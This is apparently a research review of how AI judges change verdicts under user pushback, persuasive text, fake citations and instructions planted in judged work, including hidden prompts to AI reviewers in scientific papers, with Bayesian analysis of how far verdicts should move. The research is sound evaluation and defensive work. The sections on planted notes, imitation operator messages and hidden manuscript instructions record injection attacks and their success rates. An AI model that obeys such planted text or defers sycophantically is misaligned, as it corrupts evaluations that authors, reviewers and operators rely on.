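The researchers measured ordinary variation separately by rerunning the judges, adding random characters to the prompt and reversing the order of two arguments. On average, each judge changed 2% to 9% of its verdicts in these tests. Those rates are well below most of the rates in the table, although the tests aren't a matched control for a ten-message conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge in these tests, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure, the fourth-highest rate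 of the nine judges.

Comparing items gives a different result from comparing judges. The best predictor of whether a verdict would flip was how many of the nine judges had agreed on the item before any pressure. Larger majorities went with fewer flips in all 84 combinations of task and challenge, and the correlation had an average magnitude of 0.59. The average was 0.42 for a judge's consistency on identical reruns and 0.37 for its consistency when the arguments swapped places.

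Agreement among judges may have been the better measure partly because it varies more than consistency across identical reruns. Most verdicts didn't change when rerun, so consistency can't distinguish a fairly safe verdict from a very safe one. Agreement can vary from a 6-to-3 split to a unanimous vote. This doesn't settle whether agreement can serve as a screening test, since judges can share a mistake.

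Human disagreement was a weaker predictor of which verdicts would change. WildGuard, one of the study's collections of harmful and harmless chatbot replies, records whether its human labelers were unanimous. Under pressure from the three reviewers, the judges changed 37.0% of their two-label verdicts on items where the labelers had split, and still changed 26.6% on unanimous items. The gap was almost the same size on the five-point scale.

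Where correct labels existed, 56% to 63% of the flips under the first five kinds of challenge were corrupting, as were 70% under the adaptive persuader. Every challenge opposed the judge's current verdict, so a judge that was usually right had more right verdicts to lose than wrong ones. If a judge is right on 80% of items and flips at random, 80% of its flips will be corrupting. A judge with 60% corrupting flips may therefore have given up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones. Its accuracy would still fall. With two labels, a judge that flips on 30% of items loses 6 percentage points of accuracy if 60% of those flips are corrupting.

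The scale also affected which way judges flipped. On the same items, they moved more often toward the restrictive verdict, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", when they had two labels, and more often toward the permissive one when they had the five-point scale. A platform that let people appeal an AI judge's verdicts could therefore become stricter or more lenient depending on which scale it used.

### Hard items and ordinary ones

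The researchers chose mostly difficult items, which raises flip rates if borderline verdicts are easier to change. They repeated the two-label WildGuard task on 100 items drawn at random from the whole collection to see how much this selection raised the rates.

| Challenge | Difficult items | Random items |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 28.0% | 19.6% |
| Argument | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Expert | 20.3% | 12.4% |
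| Three reviewers | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| Mixture | 28.2% | 19.6% |
| Adaptive persuader (any of three) | 69.7% | 70.3% |

The scripted challenges changed verdicts less often on the random items, by 5.3 to 12.7 points. The adaptive persuader was equally successful on both sets, so a persistent opponent that responds to the judge's reasons can apparently overturn many clear verdicts too.

In this last comparison, an item counts as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded. If each persuader succeeded on a third of the items independently of the others, together they would flip about 70%. The totals could match even if single persuaders did somewhat worse on the random items. The random sample also contained some difficult cases, and the test covered only one task. A stronger test would use only items on which each judge had given the same verdict many times.

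### First answers and later objections

In most of these experiments, the model could see its own earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested what difference that makes in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). A model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to a fictional second model, and then made a final choice. The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. The model's first answer remained visible in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the other half.

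The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer, the model never changed it. Seeing the answer provides no new evidence about the city, so the researchers interpret the difference as a bias toward supporting one's own choice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly reports that six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

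The models Kumaran and colleagues tested also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and the adviser is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement should raise the model's confidence to about 90%, and disagreement should lower it to about 63%. These changes are the same size in log-odds, but the models reacted much more strongly to disagreement than to agreement.

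The two biases help explain why a model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed. It favors its own answer until someone objects, then gives the objection too much weight. Huang and Zhang also found that, without pushback, models kept the answer in the conversation far more often than they would have chosen it afresh. Repeated sampling therefore measures how uncertain a judge is before it commits to a verdict, and may exaggerate how often it would change that verdict if asked again without pushback.

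Models were much more likely to abandon an answer that was unusual for them. Huang and Zhang replayed answers that a model had given in only a minority of its 21 runs. In nine of ten models, the opposing opinion raised the rate of switching back to the usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points. Much of this was a return to the answer the model would normally have given, and different kinds of pushback produced it. A single run of a judge can't show whether its verdict is the usual one.

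### Size and training

A model's size and training affect both how far its answers are from the threshold and how hard a suggestion pushes them. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* compared 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The suggestion came before the model answered, so it was not strictly pushback, and the comparison used only questions on which the model favored the truth without a suggestion.

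Suggestions attributed to an expert flipped 55% of answers, and those attributed to a random person flipped 46%. A user's opinion flipped between 17% and 47%, and flipped more when the user expressed more certainty. Social details that named no answer, such as the user being a professor, flipped fewer than 1%. A majority opinion stated without arguments flipped only 21%, which is further reason to suspect that much of the three reviewers' effect in *Jagged Judges* came from their arguments.

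Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made larger models more robust but did not reliably do so for small ones. The tuned version was more robust than the untuned one in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among tuned models, larger ones flipped their answers less often, even when the researchers compared answers from the same part of each model's range of margins. Greater size therefore seems to reduce the push as well as increase the margin.

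The typical answer can be a misleading guide to the flip rate. When the prompt offered a bribe for the wrong answer, tuning moved the typical answer much further from the threshold but barely changed the flip rate. The extra margin went mostly to answers that were already far enough from the threshold not to flip. Among answers close to the threshold, tuning prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones.

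The same work suggests that calibrating an overconfident model could make it easier to sway, because training that lowers its confidence also reduces its margins. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a test of calibration alone would not detect it.

### A constant push, a growing push or an override

Most of these results fit a push of roughly constant size, if that push can be large. The opinion's effect on Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 91.7 points on the ten vignettes closest to its threshold. An effect that large requires the average flip rate to rise from at most 8.3% without the opinion to at least 91.7% with it, a shift of at least 4.8 in log-odds. A push of that size would also flip a verdict that the model would otherwise give 99% of the time. Changes on apparently certain items are therefore not evidence of a different process, although ten vignettes are too few to estimate the size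 of the push precisely.

The ten-message conversations in *Jagged Judges* suggest the same thing. The arguments and the expert's opinion had almost all their effect within two messages, as expected if repeating them adds no evidence and only some verdicts can be flipped. The adaptive persuader kept producing new arguments and flipped a growing share of verdicts as the conversations went on.

But a single margin for each item can't fully explain which verdicts flip. If it could, the items that flipped most easily under one kind of challenge would also flip most easily under another. In *Jagged Judges*, flips under mild doubt had a correlation of only 0.36 with flips under the three reviewers, and flips under the adaptive persuader had correlations between 0.33 and 0.40 with flips under each other challenge. Random variation lowers these figures, but how hard a challenge pushes the judge probably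 also depends on how well it suits the item.

An override better explains the results for some combinations of model and pressure. Haiku 4.5 changed nearly every arithmetic answer that it didn't recalculate. Granite switched its medical diagnoses at the same rate whether or not it was certain. The adaptive persuader was equally successful on difficult and random items, which also suggests an override, although many accumulated arguments could produce that result without one.

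Sonnet 4.6's recalculation doesn't fit any of the three accounts. The user's objection served more as a prompt to look again than as evidence for the other answer, and the outcome depended on what the model found.

None of the pushback experiments clearly shows that the push grows with uncertainty, but they can't rule that out, because most of them counted changed answers instead of measuring shifts in log-odds. Yao and colleagues measured a nearly constant push, but for suggestions that came before the answer. Repeating their measurement for judges under pushback is harder, because token probabilities are no longer available for many commercial models, and researchers would have to estimate small chances of a different verdict from hundreds of runs per item.

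## Persuasive text and planted instructions in the judged work

Authors can also plant persuasive text or instructions for the judge in the work itself. Unlike pushback, this text is there before the judge reaches a verdict and can't adapt to the judge's replies.

### Arguments and commands

Text of this kind either argues for a verdict or commands one. An argument offers the judge a supposed reason to think the work is good. For an ideal judge, the strength of that reason depends on how much more often the text appears in good work than in bad:

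log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(P(text | good work) / P(text | bad work))

Suppose 30% of sound proofs mention that a colleague checked them, and 10% of flawed proofs do. The mention then triples the odds that a proof is sound. A judge that gave the proof a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 75%, but a judge that gave it 1% should raise that to only about 3%. The mention should also change the odds less when the judge has strong evidence of its own. A judge that has found a false step learns nothing from the colleague's approval, because the colleague evidently missed the step. And if anyone can add such a claim without effort or penalty, it will appear equally often in good and bad work, and an ideal judge will ignore it.

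A command planted in the work gives the judge no reason to think the work is good, so it can win a favorable verdict only if the judge obeys it. The judge might obey because the command arrives in the same block of text as its real instructions. If the judge obeys, the command overrides the judge's own evidence about the work. A judge that recognizes the command can instead treat it as evidence, and should count it against the work because people who submit weak work have more reason to plant commands.

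Research on question answering supports the first of these expectations. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave models documents that contradicted the models' own answers. Models switched to the document's answer more often when they had assigned their own answer a low probability. A constant push, like the one Yao and colleagues measured for suggested answers, would produce the same result. Both experiments tested question answering, though, whereas a judge also has a piece of work to examine.

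### Persuasion added to wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on mathematics, where an appeal to the judge should make no difference. They had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six benchmarks, using 40 problems from one and up to 100 from each of the others. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, first without an appeal and then with one of seven kinds added.

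The table covers four of the judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5) on all six benchmarks, so each appeal has 24 comparisons. The last column is calculated from the published changes.

| Appeal | Comparisons where the score rose | Average change where it rose | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the judge's past grades | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Effort that deserves a fair return | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
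| The judge's own values | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Approval by an expert | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Agreement by a majority | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

The researchers' averages, in the third column, leave out every comparison where the score fell. With those included, the average change over all seven appeals is about 1%, or less than 0.04 points on the five-point scale. The largest rise was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, in GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark. GPT-4o's average fell in 28 of 42 comparisons. A claim of majority support lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%, so the model may have treated it as a bad sign.

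Counting any rise in score as a success also makes the judges look more vulnerable than they were, because scores would rise in about half of the comparisons even if the added text had only random effects. Hwang and colleagues compared each altered solution only with the original, not with a version that had a neutral sentence added, so some of the changes may come from adding any text, persuasive or not.

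Whether better judges resist appeals more depends on the measure. The researchers found that larger models were not reliably harder to sway. Appeals raised scores more often for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than for one with 8 billion, and more often for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini. But among the four judges in the table, scores rose by an average of 2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.5% for the smaller Qwen model and 1.1% for the larger one, and fell by 0.7% for GPT-4o.

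The benchmarks range from simple word problems to competition and college mathematics, but the effects don't clearly follow that order. For the same four judges, the average change was 0.4% and 0.9% on the two sets of elementary problems, and 0.7% and 1.3% on the two sets of competition problems. A problem's difficulty also may not match how hard it is to spot the error in its solution. The researchers knew the solutions were wrong because they had asked for the errors, but this may not have been clear to the judges. Before any appeal, the four judges gave these wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5.

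In a smaller test, Qwen2.5 14B compared 100 pairs of solutions, with appeals added only to the first solution in each pair. The appeal to consistency raised that solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%, while the other solution's share barely changed (41% to 40.5%). The appeal may have affected only the closest comparisons, but the totals don't show which pairs changed. Adding any text to one of two similar solutions may also be enough to break a tie. Ties became rarer under every appeal in the published results, including the appeal to pity, after which the other solution won more often.

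Telling the same judge to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to strengthen the appeals, because the judge worked the persuasive language into its justification. Two appeals together had a larger effect than one. The most effective pair raised Qwen's scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the benchmark.

### Explanations of what an image shows

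Judges that must interpret an image may depend more on what the author says about it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer. A typical question asked which country had the second-lowest income on a chart. The judges labeled the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, without a reference answer.

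The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, on charts, medical images and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. The judges saw each answer alone and with several explanations, all written by the same model. One explanation was a plain justification, another was the reasoning the model had produced along with the answer, and the rest used 41 persuasion techniques.

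| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more lenient toward right and wrong answers alike. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved toward acceptance by an average of 0.39 to 0.45. Average sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from zero. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

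The averages in the table imply that the judges' sensitivity was only about 0.5 without explanations, so it had little room to fall. Sensitivity was more than 2 in Chen and colleagues' experiment on restaurant recommendations, where the criterion also shifted, but toward rejection. A supporting text can therefore make judges stricter or more lenient, perhaps depending on whether it describes the author's care or gives reasons for the answer itself.

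Two controls suggest that the reasons matter. Generic text that sounded like an explanation but contained nothing about the particular image moved the criterion slightly toward rejection (0.08), while an explanation borrowed from another question moved it much further (0.95). On average, a plain justification worked as well as a deliberately persuasive one. Three models also rated how much each persuasion technique relied on means other than evidence, and these ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect.

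The effect varied widely between judges. The eight models with downloadable weights rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when they saw an explanation. Four of the six commercial models rejected them 4 to 13 points less often, and the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them more often.

Cai and colleagues also found that seemingly firm verdicts could change. Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing the generic text. The difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the explanation's content, since ordinary variation should affect both figures.

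However, the word "definitely" is a weak guide to a judge's certainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 99% of its verdicts on wrong answers, while GPT-5.4 mini used it in about 35%. When a judge uses the word as often as Gemini did, "definitely incorrect" means little more than "incorrect". Repeated runs without an explanation would show which rejections were firm.

Easier questions offer another comparison. The researchers wrote wrong answers to 70 questions that nearly all of their screening models had solved, and the judges answered 93% of these questions correctly when asked directly. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and about 77% when they saw a persuasive one. The drop was half as large as on the main set, but most of that difference comes from where the judges started:

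| Questions | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | With persuasive argument | Drop (points) | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 42.4% | 29.9% | 12.5 | 0.55 |
| Easier set | 83.7% | 77.4% | 6.3 | 0.40 |

The last column is only a rough guide because it is calculated from averages across very different judges and items. It suggests that persuasion swayed the judges nearly as much on questions they could answer as on those they often couldn't. The easier set included no correct answers to judge, so we can't tell from it whether the judges' criterion or their sensitivity changed.

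Visual evidence can mislead judges just as a written explanation can. On a separate set of everyday photographs, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw a plain one. The figure fell to 50% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, even though the box showed only where the object was, not whether it was the right answer.

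Since the main effect was to shift the criterion, a stricter pass mark should undo much of it. Telling the judges to be conservative helped on average, but unevenly. It raised one Gemma model's rate of rejecting wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered an InternVL model's by 1 point. An operator would have to measure the shift for each judge before correcting it.

### Fake citations and tone

Citations and tone can sway a judge without giving it any argument to assess. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested both on four generative judges, which write out their verdicts. The altered answers came from Ye and colleagues' CALM framework. When a fake book reference or web link was added to the worse of two answers, the judges changed 27% to 33% of their verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 changed about as many as the others, although it could reason at length before answering.

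Subramanian didn't rerun these judges on unchanged answers, so some of the changes are probably noise. In Ye and colleagues' older experiment, judges changed 7% to 14% of their verdicts on preference pairs when given the same prompt again. If the newer judges are at least as stable, the citations had a real effect, but it was smaller than 30%.

Confident claims swayed the judges much less. When a wrong answer ended with its author's assurance that it was correct, the four judges reversed only 0.4% to 5.0% of their correct verdicts. The difference may be partly due to their instructions, which told them not to reward a confident tone and to ignore claims about grading, but didn't mention citations. The format of the verdict may matter too. Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities without writing text, reversed 9.8% of its correct verdicts when it chose between two answers and 25.3%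 when it scored them separately.

Emotional tone had by far the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry, fearful or sad changed 58% to 91% of the generative judges' verdicts. Rewriting the worse answer to sound cheerful changed only 2% to 9%. In checks by two models, nearly all of these rewrites kept the substance of the original. But the judges were also told to consider helpfulness, and an angry reply may be less helpful, so not every changed verdict was necessarily a mistake.

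### Planted instructions that count against the work

In the same experiment, Subramanian took 300 pairs of answers and added text to the wrong answer in each pair. The text was either a note that vouched for the answer and asked the judge to prefer it, or an imitation of a message from the system's operator. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. DReX-Max, Jev and Mercury-Decide are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The other judges are generative models.

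| Judge | Note to the judge | Imitation operator message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| DReX-Max | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | 23.3% | 3.1% |
| Mercury-Decide | 49.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 42.8% |

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, usually followed the note. The stronger generative judges almost never did, and some became more accurate. Haiku 5.5 was right on 74.6% of the pairs without the note and 88.1% with it. These figures imply that the note turned about 60% of Haiku's wrong verdicts into right ones and only 2% of its right verdicts into wrong ones. Subramanian attributes the improvement to the judge treating the note as evidence against the answer that contained it.

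That doesn't show that Haiku became better at telling good answers from bad, because the note always appeared in the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer containing a note would have scored 100%, but it would have scored zero if the notes had been in the right answers. Someone might exploit this reaction by adding such a note to a rival's work to get it rejected.

A judge's quality on ordinary work did not reliably predict its resistance to the note. Mercury-Decide was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning on several benchmarks, and Jev was the best-calibrated judge in the comparison. Model size did not consistently predict resistance either. Among three models of the Kev family, the note reversed 23% of correct choices for the smallest, 32% for the middle one and 36% for the largest. When these models answered a list of specific questions about each answer, the rate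 fell with size instead, from 42% to 24% to 16%.

Generative judges that almost never obeyed planted instructions still changed nearly a third of their verdicts in response to a fake citation, so resistance to commands doesn't guarantee resistance to persuasion. A developer who tested only for planted instructions would have concluded that these judges were safe. The two tests used different pairs of answers, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable.

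### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Some scientists have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, and the machine learning conference ICLR now treats this as research misconduct. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Janis Keuper in which such instructions pushed acceptance scores close to 100% for susceptible models. Its own experiment covered 12 models and 898 papers submitted to ICLR and another conference, NeurIPS. Each model reviewed every paper with and without a hidden instruction to be positive.

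Li and colleagues report the effect on papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, their threshold for acceptance. The table shows six models' results for papers submitted to ICLR in 2023.

| Model | Papers first scored below 8 | Of these, score rose | Of these, score reached 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69.7% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.5% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 8.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
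| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99.0% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 8.0% | 4.9% |

The differences between models are too large to be noise. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash raised most of their low scores, while the newest OpenAI models and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised few. A model's results could also vary greatly between sets of papers. GPT-4o mini raised 92% of its low scores for ICLR 2023 but only 26% for ICLR 2025, on the same scale.

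The planted instructions could have produced these high rates either by overriding the model's assessment of every paper or by slightly raising the scores of papers near the threshold. Nearly every score that rose also reached 8, but ICLR's scale allowed only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a paper that started at 6 reached 8 by rising a single step.

The unaltered papers were reviewed only once, so the smallest effects, such as the 8% for GPT-5.4, could be ordinary variation. The three resistant models also reportedly made fewer criticisms of 33% to 41% of the low-scoring papers, but that could be ordinary variation too, because random changes would lower the number of criticisms about as often as they raised it.

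### Why low-scoring papers can't settle the question

Using only low-scoring papers avoids a ceiling effect, in which papers look resistant just because their scores have little or no room to rise. This gives a fairer estimate of how often an instruction to be positive works.

It can't show whether borderline papers are more vulnerable, because it groups papers just below the threshold with very weak ones. Suppose 70% of a model's low-scoring papers start at 6 and 30% start at 3. If the instruction lifts every 6 to an 8 and leaves every 3 alone, 70% of the group reaches 8. If it instead lifts 70% of the papers at each score to an 8, the total is the same. Only close decisions are at risk in the first case, while the worst papers are also at risk in the second.

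The restriction also leaves out borderline papers above the threshold. A paper with an 8 may be as close a call as one with a 6, but testing how easily it would fall below the threshold requires an instruction that asks for a negative review rather than a positive one.

Comparing models doesn't help either, because "low-scoring" covers different papers for each. GPT-5.4 mini gave almost every paper less than 8, so its low-scoring group includes excellent work. Qwen3 235B gave so many high scores that its group for ICLR 2023 contained only about 26 papers, presumably the ones it rated weakest. GPT-5.4 mini's zero in the last column may also reflect how rarely it gives an 8, since the instruction did coincide with some smaller rises in its scores.

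None of the four experiments on judges measured how uncertain the judge was beforehand and grouped the results by it. Cai and colleagues came closest, by tracking verdicts according to the judge's first label. Hwang and colleagues, Subramanian, and Li and colleagues showed that persuasive or planted text can change verdicts, sometimes even on work that is plainly wrong, but their results don't establish whether uncertain verdicts change more easily.

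Decision models offer an easy way to test this. They return a probability with every verdict, so researchers could sort the pairs by that probability, add the same note to each, and measure how far the probability moves in log-odds.

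## When an uncertain judge should change its verdict

A judge that is unsure of its verdict has good reason to reverse it more readily than one with strong evidence. Whether a higher flip rate on uncertain cases is a fault therefore depends on how good the new information is.

### How far a verdict should move

Bayes' rule sets the standard, as it does for claims that authors plant in their work. In odds form,

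odds after = odds before × P(message | verdict right) / P(message | verdict wrong)

where the odds are those of the verdict being right. Suppose a source that is right 70% of the time says the verdict is wrong. The source would say so 30% of the time if the verdict were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong, so the odds should fall to three sevenths of their earlier value. A judge with a confidence of 0.50 starts with odds of 1, which fall to 0.43, or a confidence of 0.30. It should reverse its verdict. A judge at 0.95 starts with odds of 19, which fall to 8.1, or a confidence of 0.89. It should keep its verdict and be slightly less sure of it.

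Both judges lose 0.85 in log-odds, so an ideal judge behaves as the constant-push account predicts. It reverses only the verdicts it holds with less than 70% confidence. If the text has no evidential value, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither judge should change its confidence.

| Confidence before | After the source objects | After text with no evidential value | After a push of 2 in log-odds |
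|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The last column shows a judge that overreacts to the source. Like the ideal judge, it reverses one of the two verdicts, but it moves more than twice as far. A flip rate therefore can't measure manipulability, which is movement beyond what the content warrants. In log-odds, manipulability is the observed shift minus the logarithm of the ratio in Bayes' rule. A judge that moves less than the content warrants is stubborn, which is also a fault.

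The ratio is hard to know for a real objection. If an author would dispute any failing mark, the dispute is no evidence that the mark is wrong. A source that is right 70% of the time overall may be guessing on the hardest cases, where the judge is also likely to be unsure. If four independent sources, each right 70% of the time, all object, the judge's confidence should fall from 0.95 to 0.39, so reversing even a confident verdict can be reasonable. Four objections from one source should count as one. The judge's confidence must also be calibrated. If only 70% of the verdicts it holds at 0.95 are right, a single objection from a source that is right 70% of the time should lower its confidence to 0.50.

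Models can change their verdicts in response to text that contains no evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a verdict in a conversation as if the model had given it. The user then said only that they had been looking at the question again that evening. At the end of its first stage of training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict with an average probability of 0.46.

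Bad arguments don't always add to the effect of a bare claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), eight models adopted a user's answer 15.0% of the time when the user just repeated it, 12.9% when the user gave fallacious arguments and 13.2% when the user made emotional appeals. Of the adoptions that lasted to the final turn, 84% began right after the first push, so repetition added fairly little.

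### Deference as a form of updating

If models treat a user's opinion as evidence, they should give more weight to better sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on two OpenAI models and two Claude models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. They attributed that answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool. In a separate test, they described the source as having been right on 20%, 50% or 90% of earlier questions.

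The models followed credible sources more often than they followed the user, and followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. These results fit the idea that models treat opinions as evidence. A model that adopts a wrong answer from a source that is usually right isn't necessarily reasoning badly, because it can only use the evidence it has at the time.

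The researchers also tested whether the models were seeking the user's approval. They told each model that only accuracy counted, and that either the user or only a private grader would see its answer. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect either way. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer. This result doesn't rule out approval as the original cause, because a model that learned to agree from people's approval could keep agreeing even when the user won't see its answer.

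The effects came in a sensible order, but they may have been too large. Shapira and colleagues published shifts in log-odds for two small open models, on questions with four or five options. On such questions, a source that is right 90% of the time warrants a shift of about 3.3 to 3.6 toward its answer, if its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. Llama 3.1 8B shifted by 5.6 toward a wrong answer when the user asserted it without support, and by 6.5 when the claim came from a source described as reliable. Small models' token probabilities are often too extreme, which inflates both numbers, but the user's assertion still moved the model about 86% as far as the reliable source did.

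The same work suggests that deference and useful updating are hard to separate. In a test where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. Opus 5 looks much better at resisting users, but it also adopted only 27% of the same suggestions when they came from a credible source, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

Shapira and colleagues also found 1,000 weights (out of billions) in the two open models that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. General abilities stayed about the same, but the models became less responsive to reliable sources as well as to users.

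| Average shift toward the asserted answer (log-odds) | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Reliable source corrects a wrong answer | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

In Llama, the useful shift fell by about half and the harmful one by about a third. In Qwen, the harmful shift fell by more. The two behaviors therefore rely on mechanisms that only partly overlap.

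It is less clear that this applies to AI judges. Giving feedback on a user's work is closer to judging than answering a factual question is, and removing the weights didn't consistently reduce excessive praise in that feedback. On mathematical work, the measure of positive feedback rose from 47% to 57% in Llama and from 34% to 43% in Qwen. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a model should give to signals such as a user's claim of expertise.

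### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Without knowing the right answer, an experimenter can still test whether a model changes its estimate by the right amount. *BASIL* does this by asking a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule turns these three numbers into the probability the model should give once it has the evidence. *BASIL* compares this with the probability the model actually gives when the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion. The tasks were to forecast how a conversation would end, judge the morality of an action and judge whether a culture would accept an action.

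All six models shifted toward the user's opinion, with shifts ranging from 0.15 in log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.40 when the opinion was the user's and by 0.32 when it was a third party's. Llama 3.2 1B hardly shifted toward the third party's opinion, so nearly all of its shift depended on the opinion being the user's. Treating the extra shift toward the user as sycophancy assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger, which is reasonable for these tasks but wouldn't be if the user were a doctor discussing a patient.

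Even without an opinion in the prompt, the models' stated probabilities typically differed by about 0.3 from those implied by Bayes' rule. Adding the user's opinion increased this error when a model's probability was already too high and usually reduced it when the probability was too low, mostly because the opinion pushed estimates upward. A model can therefore appear more rational under pressure only because two faults partly cancel. Even a model that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can reach wrong verdicts if it starts from bad assumptions.

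### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both effects in four small open models. When a model answered correctly, they replied "I think the answer is…" and gave a wrong answer. When it answered incorrectly, they showed it a reference note that supported the right answer. They then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure.

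The worst result was for Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking task. After the training, it gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but its rate of correcting mistakes fell by 53.7 points when it received a note and by 48.9 points when the user presented the same content as their own view. The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 it also lowered at least one of the two correction rates. Some of these losses were only a point or two, which could be noise. On questions about obscure people and places, Llama 3.1 8B improved at both resisting pressure and correcting mistakes.

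Training for both goals at once worked better, but it still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. Even the successes call for caution, because the notes always supported the right answer. A model that learned to believe anything called a "reference note" would do well on this test but be easy to deceive.

Prompts have a similar drawback. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models that answered alone and were then told that four other models all disagreed. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when the others agree on a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the others agree on the right one. The table shows how resistance and receptivity changed in four of the comparisons on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

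| Instruction | Resistance (points) | Receptivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect before answering | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason first, on subjects where the answer can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reason first, on subjects that rely on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

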